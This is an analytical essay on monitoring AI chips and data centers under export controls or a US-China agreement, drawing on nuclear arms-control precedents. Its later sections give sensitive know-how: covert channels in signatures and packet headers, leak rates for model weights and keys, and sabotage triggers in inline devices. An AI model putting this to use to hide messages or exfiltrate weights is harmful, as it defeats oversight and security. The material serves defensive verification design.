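A location check required by a public law would not be a backdoor, because it would not be hidden. But Chinese officials also warned Nvidia against adding tracking features, according to a CNBC story carried by Vietnam Star, so disclosing the check would probably not have satisfied them. If the Chip Security Act passes, Nvidia may be unable to assure Beijing that its exported chips contain no tracking function, even if nothing else in them is a concern.

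### H20 and H200 sales after the summons

The United States had blocked H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again about two weeks before the summons. Nvidia expected to sell hundreds of thousands more of the chips. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* reports that the chips instead met a cool reception, and that Nvidia and its competitor AMD had to reassure the Chinese government that their processors were safe. The investor site Parameter reports in *Can New Tracking Software End the $160 Million Smuggling Crisis* that Chinese officials blocked the country's technology companies from buying Nvidia hardware after national security reviews. If so, they went well beyond the summons, which did not forbid buying the H20.

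China probably had reasons besides security for objecting to the H20. American cabinet members had publicly described it as an outdated chip whose sale could slow Huawei's growth in China. Geopolitechs notes that Chinese skepticism about the H20 rose sharply after these remarks. A government that wanted to protect Huawei would have disliked the H20 even if it were sure that nobody could track the chip.

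Beijing's later treatment of the H200 also suggests that the suspicion was not decisive. In August 2026, it let ByteDance and Tencent import limited numbers of the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20 but belongs to the same generation of Nvidia designs, Hopper. Officials convinced that Washington could shut down the H20 would have had much the same reason to keep out the H200. Nvidia may have reassured Chinese officials privately, or the officials may have decided that Chinese companies needed the chips enough to accept the risk.

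Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although less advanced chips still brought in $2.4 billion there last quarter. The US and China had both restricted the H200, so the end of sales is weak evidence about China's fear of tracking.

### The bill's progress and Nvidia's own location checks

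The Chip Security Act made little progress until March 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it. A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, as Bloomberg Government reports in *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, in *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, argued that location checks could compromise the systems that depend on the chips. The center was worried about American and allied systems, but its technical argument resembles China's, which suggests that hosts that aren't rivals of the United States could also object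 to an extra function inside their chips.

Foster has cast doubt on the claim that the checks are infeasible. In November he told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the idea in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Foster has an interest in this account because he supports the bill, but Nvidia's actions a few weeks later made it more believable. If he is right, the CAC was at least partly correct that tracking technology was mature. His account is not evidence of a remote shutdown or of any hidden function in the H20.

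That same month, news reports alleged that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reports that lawmakers and advocates said this made new chip legislation more likely. Huang resigned, but the board reinstated him on November 23. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that senior US officials had given the board confidence that his return posed no national security risk, and that an independent investigation continues. The episode gave the bill's supporters an opportunity, though it is not evidence about what Nvidia's chips contain.

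On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, the last congressional leader whose approval was needed, agreed to attach the bill to the annual defense authorization for 2027. The bill was not yet law on December 4. According to Faisal, the current version requires either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Newsroom America lists facility inspections and company attestations as alternatives to timed signals. A companion measure would bar sales of Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, to China for at least 18 months. Many of the tracked chips would therefore be in third countries, where the checks would help show that nobody had moved them to China.

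On November 30, without waiting for the law, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The Commerce Department uses the software's records in audits, and the software already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*.

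Nvidia explains that a program on the customer's server collects data such as power use, temperature and errors, and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. The chip also signs measurements of its configuration, which Nvidia's servers compare with expected values. The software uses communication delays to help judge whether a chip is at an authorized location, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Customers can read the program's source code, and the program cannot change a chip's settings. The signed measurements work only on Blackwell and newer chips, so Nvidia could not use them to verify an H20 or H200.

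When Nvidia announced the software in December 2025, it called the service optional and repeated that its chips had no tracking hardware or kill switches. Less than a year later, it made the service compulsory for one group of customers. This does not contradict Nvidia's denial to China, because the tracking depends on software that customers install. But it weakens the distinction in Nvidia's blog post, which relied on customers' consent as well as the absence of a hardwired function. Beijing could reasonably doubt that other optional functions would stay optional.

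### Two readings of China's objection

China may reject any foreign monitoring function in its data centers, or only a one-sided function that a rival imposes to enforce export controls. The proposed location check was both foreign and imposed, so China would likely have objected to it in either case. The summons is therefore probably weak evidence for one explanation over the other.

Other Chinese decisions are more informative. The Ministry of State Security's warning covered foreign technology in general, so it would have applied to a function unrelated to export controls. The rule that state-funded data centers must use domestic chips and the instruction to replace American security software also fit the first reading.

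However, Nvidia had sold the H20 in China before April 2025, and the CAC summoned the company only after American officials had proposed tracking. The CAC cited that proposal as a reason. China had also tried a special edition of Windows when it could control the updates and the data sent to Microsoft, which suggests that it cares about who controls a product as well as where it comes from.

The second reading seems somewhat more likely, but the evidence is thin. The objection may have been partly a pretext for steering buyers toward Huawei. If so, it is weak evidence of what monitoring China would accept.

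### Imposed and agreed monitoring

| | Chip Security Act | Fleet Intelligence for overseas neoclouds | Treaty sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on the function | US government | Nvidia | Both governments |
| Who receives the readings | Commerce Department | Operator and Nvidia, with Commerce Department audits | Inspecting side, after any checks the host is allowed |
| Whether the other side accepts the same monitoring | No | No | Yes, if the agreement is reciprocal |
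| What the readings are for | Export enforcement | Export enforcement | Compliance with the agreement |

Whether monitoring is agreed or imposed depends more on whether the host helped decide what the device records, can inspect it, and gets equivalent evidence in return than on whether the host signed. A neocloud in Malaysia consents to Fleet Intelligence by buying Nvidia's chips, but it may have no good alternative. China could similarly feel that a treaty was imposed if Washington threatened to cut off chips unless China signed.

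The clearest test would be for the United States to offer to accept identical monitoring in its own data centers. If China refused to discuss any version, the first reading would become much more likely. If it bargained over who builds the devices and who checks the records, the second would become more likely. A refusal would not be conclusive, though, because China might expect the United States to cheat.

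If the Chip Security Act passes, China's reaction to its different methods would also help show what China objects to. If China let inspectors count exported chips but refused chips that answer location requests, its objection would be mainly to functions inside the chip. External sensors could avoid that objection. If China refused the inspectors too, it would more likely be objecting to the purpose of the checks or to any foreign access.

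Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad may provide another test, because Fleet Intelligence could soon report on some of them to Nvidia. If Beijing told Chinese companies to avoid the providers of those chips, it would be objecting to foreign monitoring even outside China. If it did nothing, the first reading would become only slightly less likely, since the data centers are outside China.

Even if China objects only to monitoring imposed on it, it has a reason to fear monitoring it agrees to. Huang acknowledged to senators on December 3 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Inspectors who counted the chips in Chinese data centers for a treaty would probably find some of the smuggled ones, and serial numbers could help American prosecutors trace the sellers. The treaty sensors would then help expose smuggling, as the Chip Security Act is meant to do. To prevent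 this, an agreement could grant an amnesty for chips already installed, let inspectors count chips without recording serial numbers, and forbid both sides from using the readings in export cases. China might well insist on these terms, but Congress, which is about to require tracking, would find them hard to accept.

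## Foreign monitoring equipment that rival states have accepted

China's complaint about Nvidia concerned a function that Washington wanted to impose. Nuclear arms control is better evidence of how states treat monitoring they have negotiated, because the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other install equipment at the gate of a missile plant. Before that, the Soviet Union had refused on-site inspections for decades because it feared the inspectors would be spies, according to The American Conservative.

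Two international systems have since put monitoring equipment in far more countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses cameras and seals to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and a worldwide network of stations monitors for nuclear tests.

| System | What it records | Where it sits | Who owns it | What the host gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile plant gates | Size of vehicles and cargo; at Votkinsk, part of an X-ray image | Outside the plant's fence | Inspecting side | Destruction of the rival's missiles, and monitoring of the rival's plant |
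| IAEA cameras and seals | Movements of equipment and material; opened containers | Inside nuclear facilities | Usually the IAEA | Nuclear trade or, for Iran, relief from sanctions |
| Test-ban stations | Ground vibrations, sound, airborne radioactivity | Mostly far from weapons sites | Host | Data from all the other stations |

### A partial X-ray at Votkinsk

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and continued to assemble the SS-25, which was permitted. Missiles left the plant in closed canisters inside railcars, and an SS-25 canister could have concealed an SS-20.

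At Votkinsk, the United States used CargoScan, an X-ray machine that measured the length and diameter of a missile's second stage through the railcar wall. The US government considered the machine critical to monitoring there, according to the US On-Site Inspection Agency's official history, which the Federation of American Scientists hosts online.

An X-ray of the whole missile would have revealed much more than two measurements, so the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions* of December 1989 limited what the Americans could image. They could image the cylindrical part of the SS-25's second stage, which was 307 centimeters long, plus 25 centimeters at one end and 7 at the other, but not a band 139 centimeters high along the center of the missile. This left two strips showing the upper and lower edges of the stage, in pixels of 7.2 millimeters.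 The Americans could measure the stage from these strips but could not see most of its interior. The missile received its warhead only after it left the plant.

The Soviets could check these limits without understanding the American software. They marked where on the railcar the beam had to start and stop, and could shield the rest of the missile. They attached radiation detectors to the railcar inside and outside the permitted area, and both sides read them after the scan. If the image covered too much, the Americans had to erase it while the Soviets watched, and then scan again. The Americans also had to give notice before switching the machine on, and the Soviets could confirm its power and running time with their own instruments.

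The detectors were a strong safeguard because the host could measure for itself whether X-rays had reached a forbidden part of a missile. Erasure was a weaker safeguard, since an observer can't easily tell whether a computer has kept a second copy.

The memorandum also gave the host extensive rights over the rest of the equipment. The inspecting side had to send an inventory ten days before a delivery. Soviet officials could open the crates and compare the contents with an agreed list that named most items by make and model, including the IBM printers and Zenith computers. They received the installation drawings and operating manuals, and could watch the Americans install, test and use everything. The inspectors' radios could work on only one agreed frequency. The Soviet Union could buy one of the first three handheld radiation detectors that inspectors carried at other sites and study it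 for 30 days. If the host ever established that a device could do something unconnected with the treaty, the inspecting side had to remove it from the country.

### The dispute of March 1990

The two countries quarreled despite these detailed rules. American technicians installed the X-ray source in January 1990 and declared CargoScan ready, but the Soviet Union still had to approve the equipment and operating procedures, according to the history on the Federation of American Scientists site. In late February, Soviet officials objected to the storage of data on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures and the X-ray safety rules.

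On March 1 a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant, and the Soviets would not let the Americans scan it. It waited in a building under constant American observation until March 9, when Soviet officials announced it would leave. The American commander protested and had the canister opened so his inspectors could look inside. Two more missiles left that day without a scan. Secretary of State James Baker complained to the Soviet foreign minister, and experts from both countries then spent five days at Votkinsk working out changes. CargoScan was in use by the end of the month.

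Lifflander (2015) calls the episode the "Votkinsk missile crisis" and a rare low point for the treaty. The fullest account comes from the American agency involved and is on the Federation of American Scientists site. It does not list the changes, but it says they answered the Soviet concerns without reducing what CargoScan could do under the memorandum. If so, the Soviets objected mostly to how the machine was used and what it stored, and less to its American origin.

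The treaty survived the dispute partly because the inspectors had another way to check a missile. The treaty let them look inside canisters eight times a year, which was more intrusive than a scan but required no foreign electronics. The memorandum also let a railcar leave unscanned if the Americans could not repair CargoScan within four hours, unless the host or an event outside anyone's control had caused the fault. This is a precedent for letting a data center keep running after a sensor fails.

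### Soviet equipment at an American plant

Soviet inspectors arrived in July 1988 at a plant in Magna, Utah, where Hercules had made parts for the Pershing II missile. Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left the plant each week, according to the history on the Federation of American Scientists site. The inspectors watched the exits and measured any cargo large enough to be a Pershing II stage. They later installed Soviet-made television cameras, infrared beams and magnetic sensors in a prefabricated control center, which American officials had examined at the airport.

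The United States accepted a rival's electronics at the gate of a private defense contractor. It limited what the inspectors could do there mainly by escorting them. The head of the American inspection agency said escorts would "make sure they do what they have to, but no more", according to the Federation of American Scientists site.

The two sides used different equipment. Magna had no X-ray machine because the United States chose to let Soviet inspectors look at and measure every large missile stage directly. Either government could end this arrangement on nine months' notice, and the Soviet Union could then install its own imaging system, with a resolution no better than 10 millimeters. Each side could detect cheating about as well as the other, and each chose the form of monitoring that revealed the least about its own plant. An AI agreement could likewise be reciprocal even if American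 and Chinese data centers contained different sensors.

Both hosts got a great deal in return. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, including the Pershing II, which could have reached Soviet territory within minutes. Monitoring under the INF Treaty ended on schedule in 2001, after 13 years. The Moscow Times (2012) reports that people who had served on the two sides spoke of lasting friendships. Good relations among the staff may have helped with smaller problems, but the two governments had to step in to resolve the dispute over CargoScan.

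### Who supplies the equipment under START and New START

The START treaty of 1991 limited long-range missiles and bombers, and extended American monitoring at Votkinsk until 2009. It gave the host country something close to a veto over inspectors' equipment. Under the U.S. State Department's *Procedures for Delivering and Examining Equipment and Supplies Transported by Inspection Airplanes*, an escort who concluded that a device could do something unrelated to monitoring had to impound it and explain why. The inspectors could object, and both sides recorded their views in a joint document. Diplomats could take up the case later, but the device stayed out of use in the meantime.

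This rule protects a suspicious host well, but it also lets a dishonest host delay monitoring by raising one objection after another. Some delay was tolerable under START because satellites could still count missile silos and submarines. An AI agreement would need inspectors or other sensors during such delays, because satellites can't detect what chips are computing.

The annexes specify equipment in detail. The U.S. State Department's *Equipment for Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* gives the number of measuring tapes for each inspection team. The department's *Characteristics and Methods of Use of Equipment*, which covers permanent monitoring at plants, required the two sides to agree on each camera's fixed field of view. The Soviet monitors sent data home over two dedicated telephone lines and a satellite link. They could send only monitoring data, and it had to be unencrypted,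 so their American hosts, unlike Kaspersky's customers, could read whatever left the site.

The host supplied the scales inspectors used to weigh trucks. The inspecting side could accept this because a scale is easy to test with a known weight. New START, which replaced START in 2011, relied on the host even more and had no permanent monitoring at missile plants. Under its *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, the host marked every missile and heavy bomber with a unique identifier, "using its own technology". Inspectors read the identifiers during visits and could see which missile or bomber each one belonged to. If the inspecting side stored equipment in the host's country, nobody could reach it without both sides present.

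Well-designed rules were not enough to keep New START going. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

### IAEA cameras and seals

The IAEA is an international agency, not a rival state, but its equipment comes from a few member countries, including the United States and Germany, and some hosts suspect the agency of helping their enemies. It has well over a thousand cameras, many inside buildings where states handle nuclear material. These cameras are much closer to secrets than the equipment at Votkinsk was.

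An IAEA camera typically takes a still picture every few minutes, often enough to catch someone moving a fuel container. A processor inside a tamper-evident housing digitally signs each picture with a secret key. The agency later checks the signature, and the check fails if anyone has changed the picture. The signature cannot show that the scene in front of the lens was genuine, so inspectors also visit and compare the pictures with the operator's records.

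The agency uses its traditional metal seal on containers and camera housings. Each seal has a pattern of scratches inside its cap, which staff photograph before issuing it. When inspectors later remove the seal, they send it back for comparison with the photograph. Electronic seals pass light through a loop of optical fiber and record each time someone opens the loop.

Hosts usually review the equipment for safety and agree with the IAEA on where the cameras go. The European Union's nuclear inspectors and the joint agency of Brazil and Argentina share some cameras and seals with the IAEA, and each body draws its own conclusions from the same data. Where a plant operator already owns a suitable instrument, the IAEA can sometimes take a signed copy of its signal close to the sensor, before the operator's computers process it. The host then doesn't have to admit a second device, but the IAEA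 still has to check that the operator has not tampered with the sensor.

### Iran's cameras

Iran accepted extra monitoring under the 2015 nuclear deal in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. In February 2021 Iran stopped giving the IAEA the recordings from the extra cameras. The cameras kept running, but Iran held the data and promised to hand it over if the other parties restored the deal, which they never did. A host that stores its own records can withhold them. The proposed taps that give the inspecting side only hashes have the same weakness, because the host can still refuse to produce the records.

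In June 2021, saboteurs attacked a workshop at Karaj where Iran made centrifuge parts. The attack damaged some of the IAEA's four cameras there, and Iran removed them all. Iranian officials suggested that the attackers might have hacked the cameras, which the agency rejected as absurd. In December, the agency gave Iran a sample camera and technical information for Iranian security officials to examine while inspectors watched. Iran then let the agency install replacements.

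Iran's dispute over monitoring cameras is the closest precedent for a host that suspects a treaty sensor of helping an enemy. Examining a sample camera apparently satisfied Iran enough for monitoring to resume. Iran may also have been looking for a way to back down, since Western governments were threatening to censure it at the IAEA.

Six months later, in June 2022, the IAEA's board criticized Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites, and Iran responded by removing 27 cameras and other equipment installed under the 2015 deal. It left in place about 40 cameras required by its basic agreement with the agency. Iran removed the 27 cameras because it was no longer getting the benefits it had accepted them for, and because removing them put pressure on its opponents. Nobody had found a hidden function in them.

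Reinstalling the cameras could not fill the gap in the inspectors' records. The agency later said it had lost its continuous record of how many centrifuges Iran had made and could not reconstruct it. A gap in AI monitoring could be just as hard to fill, because a company can train a large model in a few months and then store copies anywhere.

### Test-ban stations in the United States, Russia and China

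The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, but more than 300 of its planned 337 monitoring facilities are running. The United States and Russia each host more than 30, and China about a dozen. The network records vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and the air, and radioactive particles and gases.

The host country owns and operates each station, which removes most of the objection to foreign equipment. An international organization in Vienna sets the technical standards, pays for much of the equipment and certifies the finished station. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* also requires the organization to give hosts the technical help a station needs to work properly. Each country receives all the others' data in return for its own.

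One reason foreign users trust a station run by a rival is that equipment there signs the data, as an IAEA camera does. The signed data stays readable, so the host can see everything it sends abroad.

But a signature can itself hide a message. In 1983 Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories who worked on this kind of monitoring, showed that some schemes allow many valid signatures for the same data, so the sender can encode secret information in the choice of signature. A host can prevent this by insisting on a scheme that allows only one valid signature for each reading.

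The second reason is that stations in other countries record the same events. To locate an explosion, analysts have to work out its latitude, longitude, depth and time. If 20 stations report when the vibrations arrived, analysts have 16 more measurements than unknowns, so a false one will probably not fit the rest. The fastest vibrations travel at about 8 kilometers a second through the rock below the Earth's crust. If a host delayed its record by two seconds, the explosion would appear about 16 kilometers too far from its station, which would be inconsistent with the other stations' records.

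A host that owns the equipment can also easily stop the data. In August 2019 an explosion during work on a Russian missile killed at least five people near the White Sea. Within days, several Russian stations that detect airborne radioactivity stopped transmitting. Their operators reported communication problems, but a Russian deputy foreign minister stressed that sending the data was voluntary. The outage may have been deliberate, because the data could have revealed something about the missile. The stations were hundreds of kilometers or more from the accident, so even a distant sensor can put a secret at risk.

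The silence itself was informative, and stations in other countries kept working. But if the host of an AI data center built and ran the only tap on a link, nobody else could record the same traffic and show that the tap had skipped some of it.

### Why an AI cluster is harder to monitor than a missile plant

Monitoring a missile plant's gate reveals very little compared with monitoring an AI cluster's traffic. An X-ray image 3.39 meters long and two meters high, with pixels as large as CargoScan's, would have about 130,000 pixels even without the forbidden band. If each pixel took two bytes, an 800-gigabit-per-second link inside an AI cluster would carry that much data in less than three microseconds. A compromised CargoScan could have revealed more about the structure of a rocket stage than the Soviet Union intended, but not how to build the missile, whereas a compromised tap on unencrypted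 traffic could copy the model itself.

Missiles are also too big to smuggle out unnoticed. The only exit from the Votkinsk plant was a gate with one rail line and one road, and inspectors let any railcar shorter than 14 meters pass. A company can send a model out of a data center in millions of small pieces over several links, so a monitor there can't ignore small transfers.

Inspectors at Votkinsk could rely on size because the treaty banned an object with known dimensions. An AI agreement might instead ban a kind of computation. According to Scher and Thiergart, a data center's operator might have to log what its chips did and repeat some of the work in a facility that both sides trust, to show that it had not trained a forbidden model. Inspectors would then need to know what happened inside the building as well as what left it.

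Fujimoto and Benz object more broadly that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check independently, while no comparable method can detect harm from an AI system in advance. This is a serious problem for an agreement about what models may do, but it matters less for one that limits computing power, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity.

Another difference is that these arrangements let states keep monitors out of some sensitive areas. The equipment at Votkinsk and Magna stood outside the plants' fences, and the United States and China choose which of their nuclear facilities the IAEA may inspect. In the 1990s the United States let the agency monitor surplus weapons material stored at weapons sites such as the Y-12 plant in Tennessee, but neither country has opened its weapons production to the agency. If the two countries exempted military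 data centers from an AI agreement in the same way, each would suspect the other of moving forbidden work there.

The closest equivalent to a factory gate may be a limit on how much data can pass between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest a limit high enough for a finished model to answer users in text but too low for the groups to train a large model together. Inspectors would need physical access to check the connections but would not need to read the code or the traffic.

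## Sensor designs meant to meet the host's objections

The Soviet Union could accept an American X-ray machine at Votkinsk without trusting its software, because Soviet detectors measured where the X-rays went. Researchers working on AI data centers want to give hosts the same kind of assurance. Some propose that both sides examine a single device until both trust it. Others doubt this will work for complex electronics, and would let each side use its own devices and check what the other's devices send out.

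### Joint vetting

In joint vetting, the host and the inspecting side both examine a device's design, manufacture and finished units. Baker and colleagues propose a simple, open design shared by all parties, along with scans, teardowns of a random sample and factory oversight. The host would also physically limit how much data a device can send and check that the data is what the two sides agreed on.

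The inspecting side also has concerns, because the device will sit in the host's building. It can insist on parts from suppliers it trusts and an enclosure that reveals tampering, and its inspectors can examine a random sample of enclosures on later visits. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that the side with an existing design share its documents and source code, then review every design decision with the other side's experts.

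These measures address some grounds for exclusion much better than others. A common design that both countries can manufacture largely removes the dependence on a foreign supplier. Legal compulsion becomes harder to exploit because a ministry would have to get any change to the device past foreign observers. Limits on communication slow spying but do little against sabotage. Everything else depends on whether the host's inspectors would recognize a hidden function if they saw one.

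Publishing the design should help specialists find flaws. A hardware security expert told Baker and colleagues about a laboratory that does 90 percent of its attack testing on open-source hardware because it is much easier to study. But specialists can still miss some flaws. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification.

### Why hardware inspection stays incomplete

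To vet a chip, a laboratory photographs its layers and compares them with the designer's submitted layout. It then checks that the layout implements the published circuit. Hardware security researchers often assume an honest designer and a dishonest factory, and in that case these comparisons address much of the risk. If a rival designed the chip, a perfect match shows only that the factory followed the rival's design, and the host still has to search the circuit for a backdoor.

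Laboratories can save time by scanning several chips in parallel, or by scanning only the part that handles security. They can also check a layout by rerunning the design software and comparing the results. For an advanced chip, this can take 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores, and the software may not produce the same layout twice. The chip in a network tap would be much simpler, so the work would be more manageable.

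Cankaya and colleagues summarize several kinds of attack on chip hardware. An attacker can hide a function in a ready-made circuit block that the designer buys from another company, alter the chemical treatment of the silicon, or swap one piece of silicon for another inside the package. Once a chip altered in any of these ways is installed, no software update can repair it. Ilhan and colleagues reviewed such attacks and found that no single countermeasure is sufficient. They recommend combining countermeasures and applying the strictest ones to the chips where an attack would do the most harm. This would save the chip industry a great deal of effort, but it would not help a host much, because nearly every sensor near its AI models would need the strictest treatment.

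A host with only a few devices to check can afford to destroy many spares. Suppose it orders twice as many taps as it needs and takes apart a randomly chosen half. If the maker altered one tap, that tap still has a 50 percent chance of being installed in the data center. To cut the chance to 1 percent, the host must order 100 taps for each one it installs. It might be able to afford that for a few dozen taps, but hardly for sensors on every chip. The method also works only if the laboratory recognizes the alteration.

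Reprogrammable chips offer some protection against sabotage at the factory, because the buyer loads the circuit after purchase and an attacker cannot know in advance which circuit to target. Cankaya and colleagues favor these chips for that reason, though they note exceptions, such as connections whose position on the chip is fixed.

Cankaya's *System Overview* recommends that researchers largely give up trying to build complex processors that two rivals can both trust. It notes that arms control researchers have worked on mutually trusted electronics for three decades and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. It also quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. Baker and colleagues are more optimistic, but they too call the precautions challenging. Joint vetting seems worth attempting for cameras and power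 meters, which can use simple chips, but Cankaya's pessimism is easier to defend for anything that processes an AI cluster's traffic.

### The gateway, step by step

The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose would monitor a data center's links to the outside world without any processor that both sides have to trust. Outgoing data would pass through it as follows:

1. The traffic reaches the gateway before the data center encrypts it for the outside world. Inspectors make sure that no other link leaves the building.
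2. A component called an active warden overwrites the parts of each packet's header that could carry a hidden message, and releases the packets on a fixed schedule.
3. The inspecting side's processor computes a hash of the contents of each group of packets.
4. The hashes leave on a separate optical fiber. The host's own equipment receives them and sends them out again with new timing, so that nobody can hide a message in the pauses between them or in the properties of the light.
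5. Optical splitters on this fiber give each side a copy of what the other side's equipment sent.

The warden protects the inspecting side from a host that wants to smuggle out the results of secret computation. For example, a sender that can choose between two port numbers for each connection can transmit one bit per connection. At 1,000 connections a second, that adds up to about 10 megabytes a day. Some header fields must be unpredictable to keep attackers from hijacking connections, so the warden cannot set them all to zero and needs random numbers that neither side controls.

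The two sides jointly generate these random numbers. The host picks a number a and the inspecting side picks a number b. Each publishes a commitment, such as a hash of its number, and reveals the number only after it has the other's commitment. They then compute r = a ⊕ b, which is 1 in every position where the bits of a and b differ and 0 where they agree. The commitments prevent either side from changing its number after learning the other's, so r is random if at least one side chose at random. The two sides can prepare large batches of these numbers in advance, so the traffic does not have to wait.

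Both sides know r, so both can check that the warden used it. The host can also recompute the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to see whether the inspecting side's processor sent anything else. The inspecting side compares the hashes it sent with what the host's equipment passed on. These checks make it hard for a corrupt processor to misbehave unnoticed.

The only components both sides have to trust are the splitters and similar optical parts. A splitter can be as simple as two glass fibers fused together, with no electronics to hide a function in. Cankaya suggests making these parts easy to swap, so either side can remove one at any time and take it to a laboratory.

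The host still needs to check each hash before it leaves the building, since a single forged hash could contain an encryption key. The host's re-timing equipment could hold each hash until the check is finished. The delay would have to be short and fixed, because the inspecting side also relies on when the hashes arrive.

Hashes can also reveal the text they cover if each one covers only a very short piece. AI models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, from a vocabulary of about 200,000. If each hash covered one token in a predictable wrapper, the inspecting side could hash the whole vocabulary in advance and look up the token behind each hash. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialized chip working for a month could guess meaningful passages of up to about seven tokens. They recommend at least ten tokens per packet, or one hash for every 100 packets.

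The gateway could benefit the host by making its models harder to steal. A thief who had broken into the host's computers might hide pieces of a model in the model's answers to customers. According to research that Cankaya and colleagues cite, repeating some of the computations and comparing the answers would slow this kind of theft more than 200-fold.

### Challenging the records

With 3,200 random challenges, the inspecting side would have about a 96 percent chance of catching a host that falsified one record in 1,000. This assumes that the check detects every false record it examines; if it detected only half, the chance would fall to about 80 percent. If the host falsified only one record in 100,000, the chance of catching it with 3,200 challenges would be about 3 percent, rising to about 62 percent with 3,200 new challenges every day for a month.

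To answer the challenges, the host would have to store everything the data center sent out. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 100,000 AI chips would need at most 1,260 petabytes of storage a year, or about €22.5 million worth of hard drives, less than 1 percent of the site's cost. The security risk may bother a host more than the expense, because the archive would contain a year of customers' conversations and be an attractive target for spies.

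Checking the records requires a second set of foreign devices, which a host may find harder to accept than the gateway. Someone has to rerun the model to show that it produced a given answer, so the model, the host's most valuable secret, has to enter the checking facility. Baker and colleagues would let the inspecting side supply and secure the computers there while the host controlled the outer room, monitored all communication and searched people on their way out. Cankaya would put the facility inside the host's data center and have each side repeat the computation on its own equipment. The fast processors doing this work would not receive the host's claimed result, so a compromised one could not copy it.

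The facility could answer each of 3,200 daily challenges with one bit, yes or no, which would limit its output to 400 bytes a day. That is too little to steal a large model, but enough to leak 12 encryption keys. Since an honest host's records should nearly always pass, the two sides could agree on a maximum number of failures and investigate if there were more.

Some failures would be innocent, such as the bit flips from cosmic rays and the checking-software mistakes that Cankaya mentions. Cankaya wants both sides to test the system for false alarms before they rely on it. Readers of the draft objected that AI agents judging what a computation was for would raise many false alarms. A cheater could then keep its alarms within the usual number until inspectors stopped taking them seriously. A host also has reason to worry about false alarms, because one could lead to a false accusation.

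### What a limit on output can prevent

The host's other defense against spying is to limit how fast a sensor can send data. A model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each consists of 8 trillion bits, or one terabyte, which is about the size of the top open models according to *The Closing Window*. If a sensor could use its entire output for stolen data, it would need the following times:

| Output limit | Time to leak the model | Time to leak a 256-bit key |
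|---|---|---|
| 1 kilobit per second | 254 years | 0.26 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 0.26 milliseconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 0.26 microseconds |

A thief could steal the model faster by compressing it first, but at the slowest rate the model would probably be obsolete long before the thief had it. No practical limit on the sensor's output rate protects a key, and a thief who already had an encrypted copy of the model would need only the key. The host should therefore never send keys unencrypted over a link that a foreign sensor can read, however slow the sensor's output is.

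The gateway could send data out much faster than the slowest rates in the table. In the most demanding case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, 100,000 chips send 200 million packets a second and the gateway hashes each packet separately, producing about 51 gigabits of hashes a second. If all of those hashes were forgeries, the whole model could be stolen in under three minutes. With one hash for every million packets, the same theft would take about five years, but the host would have to reproduce a million packets to answer a single challenge. A host that wants both small records and safe output therefore has to check the hashes as well as limit them.

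Slow output does not prevent sabotage, because a device can do damage without sending anything. It needs only a position from which it can interfere and a trigger, such as a date or a pattern in the incoming traffic. A network tap that receives a copy of the light cannot interfere with the traffic, but the warden can, because every packet passes through it. A malicious warden could drop, delay or alter packets, and the data center could lose its outside links even if no stolen data left the building.

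The host could avoid this danger by building the warden itself. The design seems to allow this, because the inspecting side can check the warden's work through the splitters. The only foreign processor in the gateway would then be the one that computes the hashes, and it could work from a copy.

Even so, the two sides would have to decide what happens when the hashing processor fails. If the host may keep sending traffic, it could disable the processor to send forbidden data. If the host has to stop, the inspecting side could cut off the data center by making its own processor fail. A second hashing processor from a different supplier would make a complete failure less likely. The two sides could also let the host send a small amount of essential traffic during longer outages.

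### What the gateway leaves out

Cankaya and colleagues call their proposal conceptual and have not built the device. They simulated part of it in software at about 39 megabits per second, while a single typical link carries 100 gigabits per second. Speed is probably not the main obstacle, because engineers have built wardens that handle 100 gigabits per second, and stock exchanges already use fast taps to keep evidence for regulators. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to take a small team a few months.

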